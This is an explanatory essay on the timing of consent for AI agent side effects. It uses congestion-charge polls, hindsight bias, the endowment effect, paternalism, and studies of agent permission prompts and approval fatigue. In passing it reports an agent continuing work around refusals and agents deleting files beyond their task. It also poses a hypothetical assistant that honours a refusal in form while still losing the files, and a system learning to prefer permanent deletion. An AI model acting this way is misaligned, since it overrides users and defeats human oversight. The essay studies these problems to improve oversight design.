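Most approval prompts appear before an agent acts, but Zhong and colleagues' file system lets the agent make its changes first and then asks the user whether to keep them. The order matters because once a change has happened, people often come to accept it even if they opposed it beforehand. But if it turns out badly, they may condemn a decision they would have approved. This evidence comes from road charges, medicine, mock trials and laboratory markets, so applying it to AI side effects is an extrapolation.

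### A road charge that became popular

In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial of a charge on drivers crossing the boundary of its inner city. The mayor had promised not to introduce one, and only 3% of newspaper articles on the subject had been positive. Opponents called for a referendum, confident of winning, but politicians scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked residents how they would vote:

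| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes, excluding "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge made permanent | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge in place | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge in place | 68% |

A referendum in 2005 would probably have ended the plan, but in the 2006 referendum voters kept the charge, with 53% of valid votes. The surveys covered slightly different areas, but this accounts for only about 3 points of the rise in support.

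Residents' beliefs about the charge changed much less than their votes. This seems to fit poorly with the simple explanation suggested by Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, that residents tried the charge, saw that it worked and found out that they liked it. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 22%, but the share of residents who thought the charge reduced congestion rose only a little in 2006 and had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among car owners who often paid, it rose from 15% to 53%.

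Eliasson suggests that people's reference point moved. Before the trial, the charge was a loss and the faster journeys were a gain. Once people were used to both, abolishing the charge would have meant losing the faster journeys, and loss aversion would make that loss weigh more heavily. Eliasson also suggests that people had no settled attitude to congestion charges and borrowed one from something familiar. Someone who thought of the charge as a "road toll" would borrow their dislike of taxes, and someone who thought of it as an "environmental charge" would borrow their concern for the environment. The surveys can't fully separate the first explanation, which depends on timing, from the second, which depends on description. The authorities had switched the charge off before the referendum, so people who voted for it were voting to bring it back. If the reference point explains that result,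 voters must still have been comparing their options with the roads as they were during the trial.

### Did people learn something?

Studies of other cities also suggest that support depends on the reference point. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014) surveyed Gothenburg residents by post before and after the city introduced a charge in 2013. They attributed the rise in support mainly to status quo bias, a preference for whatever is already in place, and none of it to benefits being larger than people had expected. Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing four cities. *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that support in Sweden later fell slightly when the authorities revised the charges. This fits the same explanation,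 since a revision is a new change, although people may simply have disliked the new terms.

Evidence from New York gives more support to the explanation that people's views shift because they learn about the change. In January 2025, the city introduced a $9 toll for most cars entering lower and central Manhattan. Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, surveyed people in the region before the toll began and one month after. Support rose from 38% to 41%, opposition fell by 8 percentage points, and the share of people who could name the correct toll rose from 35% to 53%.

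In an experiment, Yang then showed randomly chosen respondents how the toll had affected driving times, mostly on routes they didn't use. Evidence of faster journeys raised support among opponents by 9 points, and evidence of slower journeys lowered it among supporters by 10. People whose own commutes had become faster tended to notice, but they were no more likely than others to become supporters. The experiment shows that information can change people's minds about a toll, but not how much of the actual shift was caused by information.

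Polls on the same toll show how easily the effects of timing and wording get mixed up. In December 2024, 51% of voters opposed Governor Kathy Hochul's plan to bring back the toll and 29% supported it (NY1, 2025). After the toll began, the pollsters asked whether it should "remain" or "be eliminated". By June 2025, 44% favored eliminating it and 37% favored keeping it (Siena College, 2025). Opponents' lead had shrunk from 22 points to 7, but the new question also made eliminating the toll, rather than bringing it back, the change that voters were asked to support.

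### Forgetting the earlier objection

Asking people afterwards whether they used to object doesn't reliably recover their earlier answer. In Stockholm, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by 19 points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same year, only 13% said so, fewer than the number who must have switched sides. People also underestimated how much their own behaviour had changed. Their answers implied they had cut their car trips across the boundary by 5% to 10%, while counts showed a fall of about 30% in private trips.

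An office worker who now says "I never minded losing that folder" may therefore be sincere but wrong. To find out whether a deletion went against someone's wishes, an operator needs a record of what that person said at the time.

Acceptance can also begin within days. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested whether people rationalise a change, meaning that they talk themselves into seeing it in a better light, more strongly once it takes effect than while they are still expecting it. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes the three studies:

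- **A ban on selling plastic water bottles in San Francisco.** People who answered a survey on the Tuesday after it began were more favourable than those who answered on the Tuesday before.
- **A ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario.** Smokers surveyed again after it began said that less of their smoking had taken place in those areas than they had said at first. Smokers surveyed again just before it began didn't revise their answers.
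- **Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017.** Americans rated his presidency more favourably in the three days afterwards than they had beforehand. This included people who had preferred another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

The first study compared different people, so the two groups may not have been alike. In the second, some smokers may have been reluctant to admit to something that had become illegal. The third is harder to dismiss because Laurin surveyed the same people twice before the event and once after, and the disappointed ones moved in the same direction as the rest. The size of the effect depends on the issue. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, Laurin notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court legalised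 same-sex marriage.

Laurin concludes that polls about a planned change overestimate how much people will oppose it once it is in force. That would help an operator predict how many workers will complain about a deletion. The prediction wouldn't amount to permission to delete anything, because people may still refuse a loss they are expected to get used to.

### Patients who feel better than healthy people expect

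Healthy people tend to think a serious illness or disability would make them more miserable than it makes the people who have it. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, studied patients with kidney failure who depended on a machine to clean their blood. They asked patients and healthy people to report their mood at many moments in daily life, rather than give a general impression of how their lives were going. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people asked to predict the patients' moods had expected them to be.

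Ratings of health show a similar gap. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* compares 5,037 chronic back pain patients' ratings of their own health with the Dutch public's values for the same conditions. The patients' ratings averaged 0.069 higher on a scale where 1 is full health. The gap may come from living with a condition rather than from other differences between patients and the public. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public valued hypothetical conditions almost identically, although the results varied with the method of asking. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own condition.

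Patients may also use the scale differently, so that a 7 from someone who is ill doesn't mean the same as a 7 from someone healthy. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, a paper on the well-being of brain-injured patients, research suggests that this can't be the main explanation. Healthy people seem to focus on what an illness would take away and overlook the rest of life and their own ability to adapt. A worker asked about losing a folder could make the same mistake by picturing the day someone needs an old file and forgetting the months when nobody does.

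### When the outcome is bad

If a colleague does need the file, the worker's later answer may be harsher than the earlier one would have been. Leslie (2019) describes a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group wasn't told how the war ended. Four other groups were each told a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been at the start. Although the instructions told people to ignore what they knew, each of the four groups on average rated the outcome it had been given as the likeliest, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

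Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether it affects judgments of negligence, which the law bases on what someone could have known before an accident. They used a rule that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

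In their invented case, a city had to decide whether to pay a drawbridge operator $100,000 a year to prevent floods in winter. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the precaution was worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a flood exceeded 10%. People could disagree about whether it did, because the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge.

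Seventy-six Stanford students heard half an hour of nearly identical testimony. Some heard it as a planning hearing before the decision, and 24% wanted the city to hire the operator. The rest heard it as a trial after a flood, and 57% held the city liable for not hiring one. The 33-point gap is uncertain by about 22 points either way. Half of the trial group heard a judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have gone differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of those who heard it found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

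Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame, while a planning meeting doesn't. They doubt that this explains the result, because the trial groups also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. They add that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. The gap alone can't show which group was closer to the truth.

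Outcomes affect people's judgments of a decision even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to judge medical decisions from descriptions that stated the risks. People rated the same decision as better when the patient did well than when the patient did badly, an effect called outcome bias. The first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated both versions. In 2023 Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, each of whom rated only one version, and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as a success in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

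Judging by results is sometimes sensible. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, considers outcomes as possible evidence of a decision's quality. Suppose an assistant checks whether anyone uses a folder before half of its deletions and skips the check before the other half. Deletions lead to a complaint 4% of the time with a check and 20% of the time without one. After a complaint, the chance that the assistant skipped the check rises from 50% to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%. A worker who can't see what the assistant did is right to suspect carelessness. If a log shows that the assistant did check, the complaint is no longer evidence that it skipped the check, and blaming it more than after a harmless deletion would be outcome bias.

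### Wrongs that have not happened yet

Hindsight and outcome bias make people judge an act more harshly after a bad result. When people have learned nothing new, though, they may judge it more harshly beforehand. Caruso (2010), in *When the future feels worse than the past*, reported seven studies of identical acts placed in the past or the future. According to the summary in Sjastad and Baumeister (2019), *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions*, people in six of the studies condemned a wrong more strongly if it was going to happen than if it had already happened. In the seventh, a future donation seemed more generous than a past one. Sjastad and Baumeister's own four studies, with 915 participants, found the same pattern in how people judge themselves. People thought they would deserve more blame for future misdeeds than for past ones, and more credit for future good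 deeds.

Caruso's explanation is that emotions prepare people to act, so they are stronger when there is still something to do. Burns, Caruso and Bartels add that the future is usually more uncertain and easier to control than the past, and link this to people seeing future wrongs as more intentional. On this account, a worker who says "That would be unacceptable" objects so strongly partly because objecting could stop the deletion. The same worker could say "It's not ideal" the next day without changing their mind about the folder's value.

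An operator who asks only afterwards will therefore get answers that depend partly on luck. The worker will tend to be more lenient than they would have been in advance if nobody has missed the folder, and harsher if a colleague has just lost a week's work. Neither answer is a good substitute for the one the worker would have given beforehand.

### Prices for getting and for giving up

Economists have measured a similar difference in money. Willingness to pay is the most someone would give for a thing, and willingness to accept is the least they would take to part with it. In 1990 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some students and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. The median was $7.12. Other students, who had no mug, would pay $2.87 for one. A third group could choose between a mug and money, and they valued the mug at $3.12. The choosers and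 the sellers faced the same two outcomes, a mug or cash, but only the sellers already owned the mug.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler called this the endowment effect and explained it by loss aversion. Limited budgets can also cause such gaps, because people can't pay more than they have but can demand any amount. This matters for a forest or a family archive but hardly for a mug.

If the effect carries over, an assistant that deletes a folder and then asks whether to restore it puts the worker in the position of a buyer rather than an owner. Asked before the deletion, the worker considers how much free space would make up for losing the folder. Asked afterwards, the worker considers how much free space they would give up to get it back. The same worker could therefore want to keep the folder if asked before the deletion, but not think it worth restoring if asked afterwards.

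Some economists doubt that ownership causes the gap. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect"*, suspected that participants misunderstood the experiments. For instance, sellers are used to haggling, so they may ask for more than their true minimum even when this can only harm them. When Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier researchers had used separately, including training and paid practice, the gap for mugs disappeared, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis would predict.

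The result has not settled the matter:

- Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011), in an article also called *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, point out that Plott and Zeiler had also collected data on lotteries, where the gap persisted under the same procedures. Their own experiments confirmed both results.
- Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to repeat the result for mugs and failed.
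- *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary* reports an experiment designed to identify who had understood the procedure, and misunderstanding turned out not to be necessary for a gap.

Misunderstanding therefore probably explains part of the gap in some experiments, but not the whole gap in every experiment. A worker answering an assistant has had no training or paid practice, so the studies that didn't provide them are probably closer to the worker's situation.

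An operator who asks after the change probably can't convert the answer into the one it would have received before. In a representative survey of 3,000 American adults, reported in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017) found that the amount someone would pay for a thing only weakly predicted the amount they would accept for it. No single multiplier turns one amount into the other, as it would if everyone counted losses about double.

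### Objecting to the change and to undoing it

A person can object both to a change and to its reversal without their tastes changing. As an invented example, suppose that deleting a folder takes away something worth 10 to a worker and frees up space worth 14. If gains and losses counted equally, the worker would be 4 better off. If losses count double, the worker counts the deletion as a net loss of 6 (14 minus 20). Once the worker has the free space, getting the folder back means giving up that space, which counts as a net loss of 18 (10 minus 28).

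- **Before the deletion,** the worker has the folder and lacks the space. Deletion scores 14 − (2 × 10) = −6, so the worker refuses.
- **After the deletion,** once the worker is used to the space, restoring the folder would bring back 10 and take away 14. It scores 10 − (2 × 14) = −18, so the worker refuses that too.

With losses doubled, the worker would refuse both the deletion and its reversal for any amount of space worth between 5 and 20.

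The worker's preference can flip well before they are fully used to the change. Halfway through, they expect half the old benefit (5) and half the new one (7). Leaving the folder deleted then brings a gain of 7 and a loss of 5. Losses count double, so this scores 7 − 10 = −3. Restoring the folder brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 7, which scores 5 − 14 = −9.

| How far the reference point has moved | Score for leaving it deleted | Score for restoring it |
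|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −6 | 0 |
| A quarter of the way | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Halfway | −3 | −9 |
| All the way | 0 | −18 |

The worker starts to prefer the deletion once the reference point has moved more than a quarter of the way. This would fit what happened in Stockholm, where public opinion shifted within four months, although nobody measured residents' reference points.

Polls on New York's toll show a similar double objection. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in March that the city's voters opposed the toll by 54% to 41%, but also disapproved of President Trump's action to end it by 49% to 45%. At least 3% must have objected to both, and the share could be much larger. CBS News' *6 in 10 say they want NYC congestion pricing to continue* reports another poll in which 47% of people opposed the toll and 27% supported it, despite the majority in the headline. Loss aversion is only one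 possible explanation, since some voters may have disliked both the toll and the president overruling the state.

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for such cases. Under this test, someone who objects to both raising and lowering a quantity should explain why its present level is best. The worker might have a good explanation, such as the trouble of switching back and forth. Without such an explanation, the worker's objection may reflect only where they started.

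### Consent given beforehand

When the earlier and later answers conflict, the argument for counting the earlier one is that the worker can still prevent the change when giving it. Dworkin's philosophical essay *Paternalism*, about interfering with people for their own good, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that protecting others is the only justification for interfering with an adult's freedom. If the folder belongs to the worker alone, a follower of Mill would say that a refusal should be final, even if the assistant correctly predicts that the worker would later be glad of the space.

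Requiring consent beforehand has drawbacks. In the invented case, it blocks a change that leaves the worker 4 better off when gains and losses count equally. Stockholm's residents would have voted down a charge that two-thirds of them later wanted to keep. Prior consent also covers only what the worker understood when they agreed, not a missing backup that nobody mentioned or an accident that the assistant hadn't foreseen. Nor does one worker's consent cover colleagues who use the same folder.

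### Approval that comes later

Dworkin also considered consent given afterwards. Parents make children go to school or the dentist without waiting for them to agree. Chwang quotes Dworkin's description of this as a parent's "wager" that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin called this kind of consent future-oriented because it depends on what the child will come to welcome. In 1977 the philosopher Rosemary Carter developed the idea into a general defence of paternalism. Critics attacked it so heavily that most philosophers gave it up, although Chwang still defends a version.

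Later consent is a weak guide to action because nobody has it when they need to decide. An assistant that deletes the folder because the worker will approve is relying on its own prediction. A parent also relies on a prediction of later approval, but on behalf of a child who can't yet judge. An office worker can already judge, so the assistant could ask first.

The philosopher C. L. Ten gives later answers a more limited role in the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*. Suppose someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger, and a bystander pulls them back. If the person then objects, Ten argues that it would be wrong to stop them again, but that the first interference remains justified as long as the bystander didn't know they would object.

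In the folder case, if the worker objects after the deletion, the assistant should restore the folder if it can and stop deleting others like it. The objection doesn't prove that the assistant acted wrongly, because the assistant may have had good reason to expect the worker to agree. The worker's later approval is a reason to leave the folder deleted, but it doesn't make an unauthorised deletion authorised.

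### What an informed person would want

A third standard is the answer the worker would give if they knew all the relevant facts, whether or not anyone asks them. It deals with ignorance better than the other two, because under it little weight is given to a yes from someone who didn't know the backup was missing, or to a no from someone who wrongly believed the folder held this year's accounts.

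Health economists have argued for decades about who is informed in this sense. To compare treatments, they combine length of life with its quality, so someone has to say how bad each condition is. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 papers on whether these values should come from patients or from the public. They sorted the arguments into 16 for patients and 19 for the public. Some who favor patients' values hold that the public's are wrong because healthy people don't foresee how well they would adapt, while some who favor the public's values see adaptation as a problem with patients' own. The agency that assesses treatments in England and Wales recommends the public's values, while a Swedish agency prefers those of people living with the condition.

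The invented case shows why more facts may not settle such disputes. The worker knows exactly what the folder and the space are worth both before and after the deletion, yet gives opposite answers. An adviser who wants the informed answer therefore has to choose a starting point as well as a set of facts. One option is to imagine the worker with neither the folder nor the space, like the students who chose between a mug and money. Given a choice between a folder worth 10 and space worth 14, the worker would take the space.

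That choice is fair only if the doubled loss is a mistake. If the worker expects to miss the folder badly and then hardly notices, the 20 was a bad forecast and an adviser can reasonably correct it, just as one could correct a healthy person's misjudgment of life on dialysis. But if losing the folder would hurt twice as much as having it helps, the −6 reflects a real effect on the worker, and ignoring it would leave out part of the harm. The studies of patients suggest that people often overestimate lasting harm to their well-being. They don't show that people do this for every loss, and few researchers have asked about anything like a deleted archive.

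### Changes that produce their own approval

All of these standards are hardest to apply to changes that themselves cause people to approve of them. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Patients whose colostomy was permanent adapted to it, while those who could hope to have it reversed did not. If anyone had asked the permanent patients for their approval, it would have partly reflected the lack of an alternative.

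Later approval is the least reliable guide in such cases, because it can follow a harmful change as easily as a good one. If the numbers in the invented case are reversed, so that deletion takes away 14 and provides 10, the deletion scores 10 − 28 = −18 beforehand. Afterwards, restoring the folder scores 14 − 20 = −6, so a worker who is fully used to the harmful deletion also refuses to undo it. The worker comes to prefer the harmful deletion only after the reference point has moved three-quarters of the way, compared with a quarter for the good one. In this simple model, an operator can tell the changes apart by asking between those two points, but not by asking later.

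If a worker is asked for consent before a change, the change can't influence the answer. But requiring prior consent also rules out changes that people can learn to value only by living with them, which is why parents don't rely on their children's prior consent. Adults can compromise by consenting to a trial with an agreed end and deciding later whether to continue. Stockholm's trial came close to this, although residents had no vote on whether to start it.

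Under the informed standard, how much an approval counts depends on how it came about. Helgesson and colleagues list several kinds of adaptation that researchers have distinguished among patients. Some patients get better at using the abilities they still have, some take up other activities that serve the same goals, and some protect their happiness by wanting only what they can still achieve. A worker who has learned to find everything by searching has adapted in the first way, and their approval is good evidence that the deletion did little harm. A worker who has just stopped expecting to find old records would also tell the assistant that they don't mind, but they have adapted in the last way.

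One way to distinguish them is to offer the folder back. If the assistant has kept a copy, and the worker reads a list of its contents and still declines, the approval doesn't come from having no choice or from forgetting what was there. The assistant can't make that offer if the files are permanently gone. If people adapt to lost files as Smith's patients adapted to colostomies, permanent deletions will attract more approval than recoverable ones. An AI system trained on ratings collected afterwards could then learn to prefer permanent deletion.

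## When an AI system should ask: standing rules, plans, single actions or review afterwards

An assistant can ask about the shared folder weeks before any clean-up, when it proposes how to free the space, just before it deletes the folder, or after deleting it.

| Moment | Question about the folder | What the worker can't yet tell |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rule, a permission set in advance for a whole class of actions | "May I delete shared folders always, never, or only after asking?" | Which folders the rule will cover |
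| Plan | "I'll delete the old shared folder, then empty the bin. Shall I start?" | What problems will turn up during the work |
| Runtime prompt, a request to approve one action just before it happens | "Delete this folder now?" | What the later steps will bring |
| Review afterwards | "I've deleted the folder. Shall I leave it that way?" | Which losses have yet to show |

Many people already combine these approaches. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52% check the result at the end and 51% set limits in advance. These habits are self-reported, so they don't show which moment catches the most unwanted side effects.

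### Phone permissions as a parallel

Android's designers faced the same choice earlier. Android once showed people everything an app requested access to before they installed it, and later began asking when an app first needed something sensitive, such as the phone's location. People installing an app haven't yet seen what it does with that access, whereas someone who has just opened a map can see why the app needs a location.

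Salerno and colleagues cite research that found Android users paid limited attention to permissions and often misunderstood them, and that people's willingness to grant access depended on the context. Both findings support asking for permission during use, but they don't show how much timing alone changes people's answers.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither asking for permission at installation nor prompting for each piece of data suits agents. An agent often works out what data it needs only after the user has set a task, so it can't list everything at installation. One task may also need many pieces of data, while a phone app typically asks for a handful. Prompting for each would undo much of the benefit of delegating.

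In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users of these agents mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they could barely inspect or control. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode.

### An experiment with three permission designs

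One standing rule can replace dozens of prompts. Yan tested standing rules in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were part of the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach. Five of the seven were side effects, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and the other two only read private data.

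The participants worked under one of three designs:

- **Deciding on every action.** 34 people allowed or denied each of the 18 actions as it came up.
- **Automatic screening.** 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after a language model had let the other eight through.
- **Setting rules first.** 35 people chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then saw prompts only for actions covered by an "ask" rule.

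| | Decided on every action | Automatic screening | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approved deleting the timesheet when prompted | 12 of 34 | 16 of 44 | 17 of 29 |

The people who set rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic screening, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-setters took 129 seconds on average, including the time spent setting rules, compared with 142 for those who decided on every action, but that difference could also be due to chance.

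The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 allowed the action automatically. "Ask" was a sensible choice for deletion, since a ban would also have stopped the assistant from removing a duplicate itinerary, which was part of the job. But 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, though they couldn't have known that when they set the rule. In this group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead, and people had approved 133 of them at a prompt.

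### How far to trust the comparison

The approval rates of 66.8% and 40.3% aren't directly comparable, because the two groups saw different prompts. Someone who sets "never" for deletion is probably more opposed to deletions than most people but is never prompted about one, so the rule-setters' approval rate leaves out some of the most likely refusals. This can't explain the whole gap, though. The 35 rule-setters faced 245 cases of overreach in total and approved 133. Even if they would have refused every case they weren't prompted about, their approval rate would be 54%, still above 40.3%.

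Assignment to the groups was also only partly random. Yan first assigned people to all three designs at random, then recruited more for the rule-setting group alone. In the random part of the sample, the rule-setters blocked 25 points less overreach than those who decided on every action, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But that part included only 16 rule-setters, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 points. The day was also imaginary, so nobody lost a file by carelessly approving an action.

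An action can also overreach without having a side effect people object to. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Of those who decided on every action, 88% allowed it, as did everyone in the rule-setting group who saw the prompt. Counting that call as a failure of protection seems harsh. Without it, the approval rates are 32% and 61%, so the pattern doesn't depend on that call.

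Yan's study can't show why the rule-setters approved more. Prompt fatigue is an unlikely reason, since they saw fewer prompts than the people who refused more. Perhaps people who have just chosen "ask me first" see a prompt as proof that the rule is working, and relax. The study gives little support to the idea that people treat a question as evidence that something may be wrong with the action. Yan told the people with automatic screening that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request, so for them a prompt was a warning sign. Seven of their ten prompts did concern overreach, compared with seven of 18 for people who decided on everything, yet the group with screening approved slightly more overreach.

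People's earlier answers were a poor guide to their later ones. Before the simulated day, everyone said what the assistant should do in eight situations. The rule-setters later received 56 prompts about kinds of overreach they had said should "never" happen, and they approved 24 of them. Timing alone may not explain these approvals, because the wording had also changed. The early question described deleting "an old record of yours that you didn't ask it to touch", while the later prompt proposed permanently deleting an old work timesheet without mentioning that nobody had asked for this. The worker who rejected the deletion at first and later approved it was therefore answering a different question.

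### Rules that people do commit to

People settle more in advance when the question is narrower. Wu and colleagues had 205 people train an imaginary assistant by deciding whether it could share particular pieces of data with particular tools. On average they chose "always share" 34% of the time and "never share" 11% of the time, so about 45% of their answers would also apply to future requests. In Yan's study, only 19% of rules settled the matter. The studies differ in many other ways, including their subject and Wu and colleagues' request that people teach the assistant their preferences, but it is easier to say "always" about a calendar entry than about everything "delete" might cover.

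A permanent answer also continues to apply if it was based on a mistake. Wu and colleagues sometimes had the assistant request data that the task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed that the data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time, and in 30% of cases they told the assistant to always share it. With a runtime prompt, the same misunderstanding would have released the data only once.

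Experienced users of coding agents err in the opposite direction from Yan's participants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Yan's participants set their rules before seeing any prompts, whereas Claude Code's users can click "don't ask again" in the middle of a job. A rule made at that moment may reflect a wish to stop the interruptions more than a judgment about the command.

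Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they can reflect fatigue or a deadline. One practitioner told the researchers that with three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." This warning matters for any assistant that learns from past answers.

Even a "never delete" rule works only if the software can identify which actions are deletions. Yan separately tested a language model that sorted 120 software tools into kinds of action, using their developers' descriptions. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Referring doubtful cases to the user reduced this to 11% but produced more unnecessary prompts. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the rate may be lower in everyday use. The errors didn't affect the experiment with people, because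 Yan had fixed the categories there by hand.

### Plans and single commands

A plan falls between a general rule and a single prompt. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. The company cites this as a sign that people examine plans but click through prompts. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, and Anthropic published the figures to justify a product change that would replace most prompts with an automatic check by default.

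One problem is the unit of counting. A single plan may lead to dozens of commands. If a user refuses each command with an independent chance of 3%, the chance of at least one refusal over 16 commands is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39%

which matches the rejection rate for plans. Over 40 commands it is 70%. Real refusals aren't independent, but the sum shows that the same figures are compatible with people objecting at least as often, per task, to commands as to plans.

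Plans and commands differ in more than their timing. A plan describes the whole job in ordinary language, while a prompt may show a line of code whose effect on the user's files is hard to see. A plan is also easy to reject because no work has begun, and people who reject one often just want the job done another way. A developer might turn down a plan for being slow or clumsy without minding any of its side effects. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same description of the same deletion either in a plan or just before it happened. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary use, where people see both plans and prompts.

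A clear advantage of asking about a plan is that a refusal covers the whole approach. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, after which it stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee felt that it had found a way around what they had refused. Refusing a single command doesn't show whether the person objects to the command or to its result. If a worker refuses to let an assistant delete a folder because they want to keep the files, the assistant could comply and still lose the files by moving them to a temporary drive that empties itself overnight.

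Approving a plan can't replace every later question, though. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. An early mistake can ruin every step that depends on it, so a check halfway through limits how much people have to redo.

### Approval fatigue

When prompts come too often, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. The company's August 2026 article puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. The test of attention is whether people refuse the rare requests they should refuse.

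Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

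The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so. More troubling, about 83% of the testers let the dangerous command through before 50 prompts could have tired them, so asking less often would leave most of the problem in place. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, and others may not have understood the command. All of them were working on code that wasn't theirs, and people guarding their own files might do better.

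Users probably wouldn't review permission requests as well as they expect. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The two groups aren't the same people, but a gap that large suggests an operator shouldn't rely on users' own accounts of how closely they look.

An approval given out of fatigue is weaker evidence of a worker's views than one influenced by wording. A worker who says yes to "clear out" and no to "delete" has at least responded to the question. If the worker approves the fiftieth prompt without reading it, they have expressed no view on the folder, and a clearer description wouldn't have changed the answer.

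### Feedback before and after people see the result

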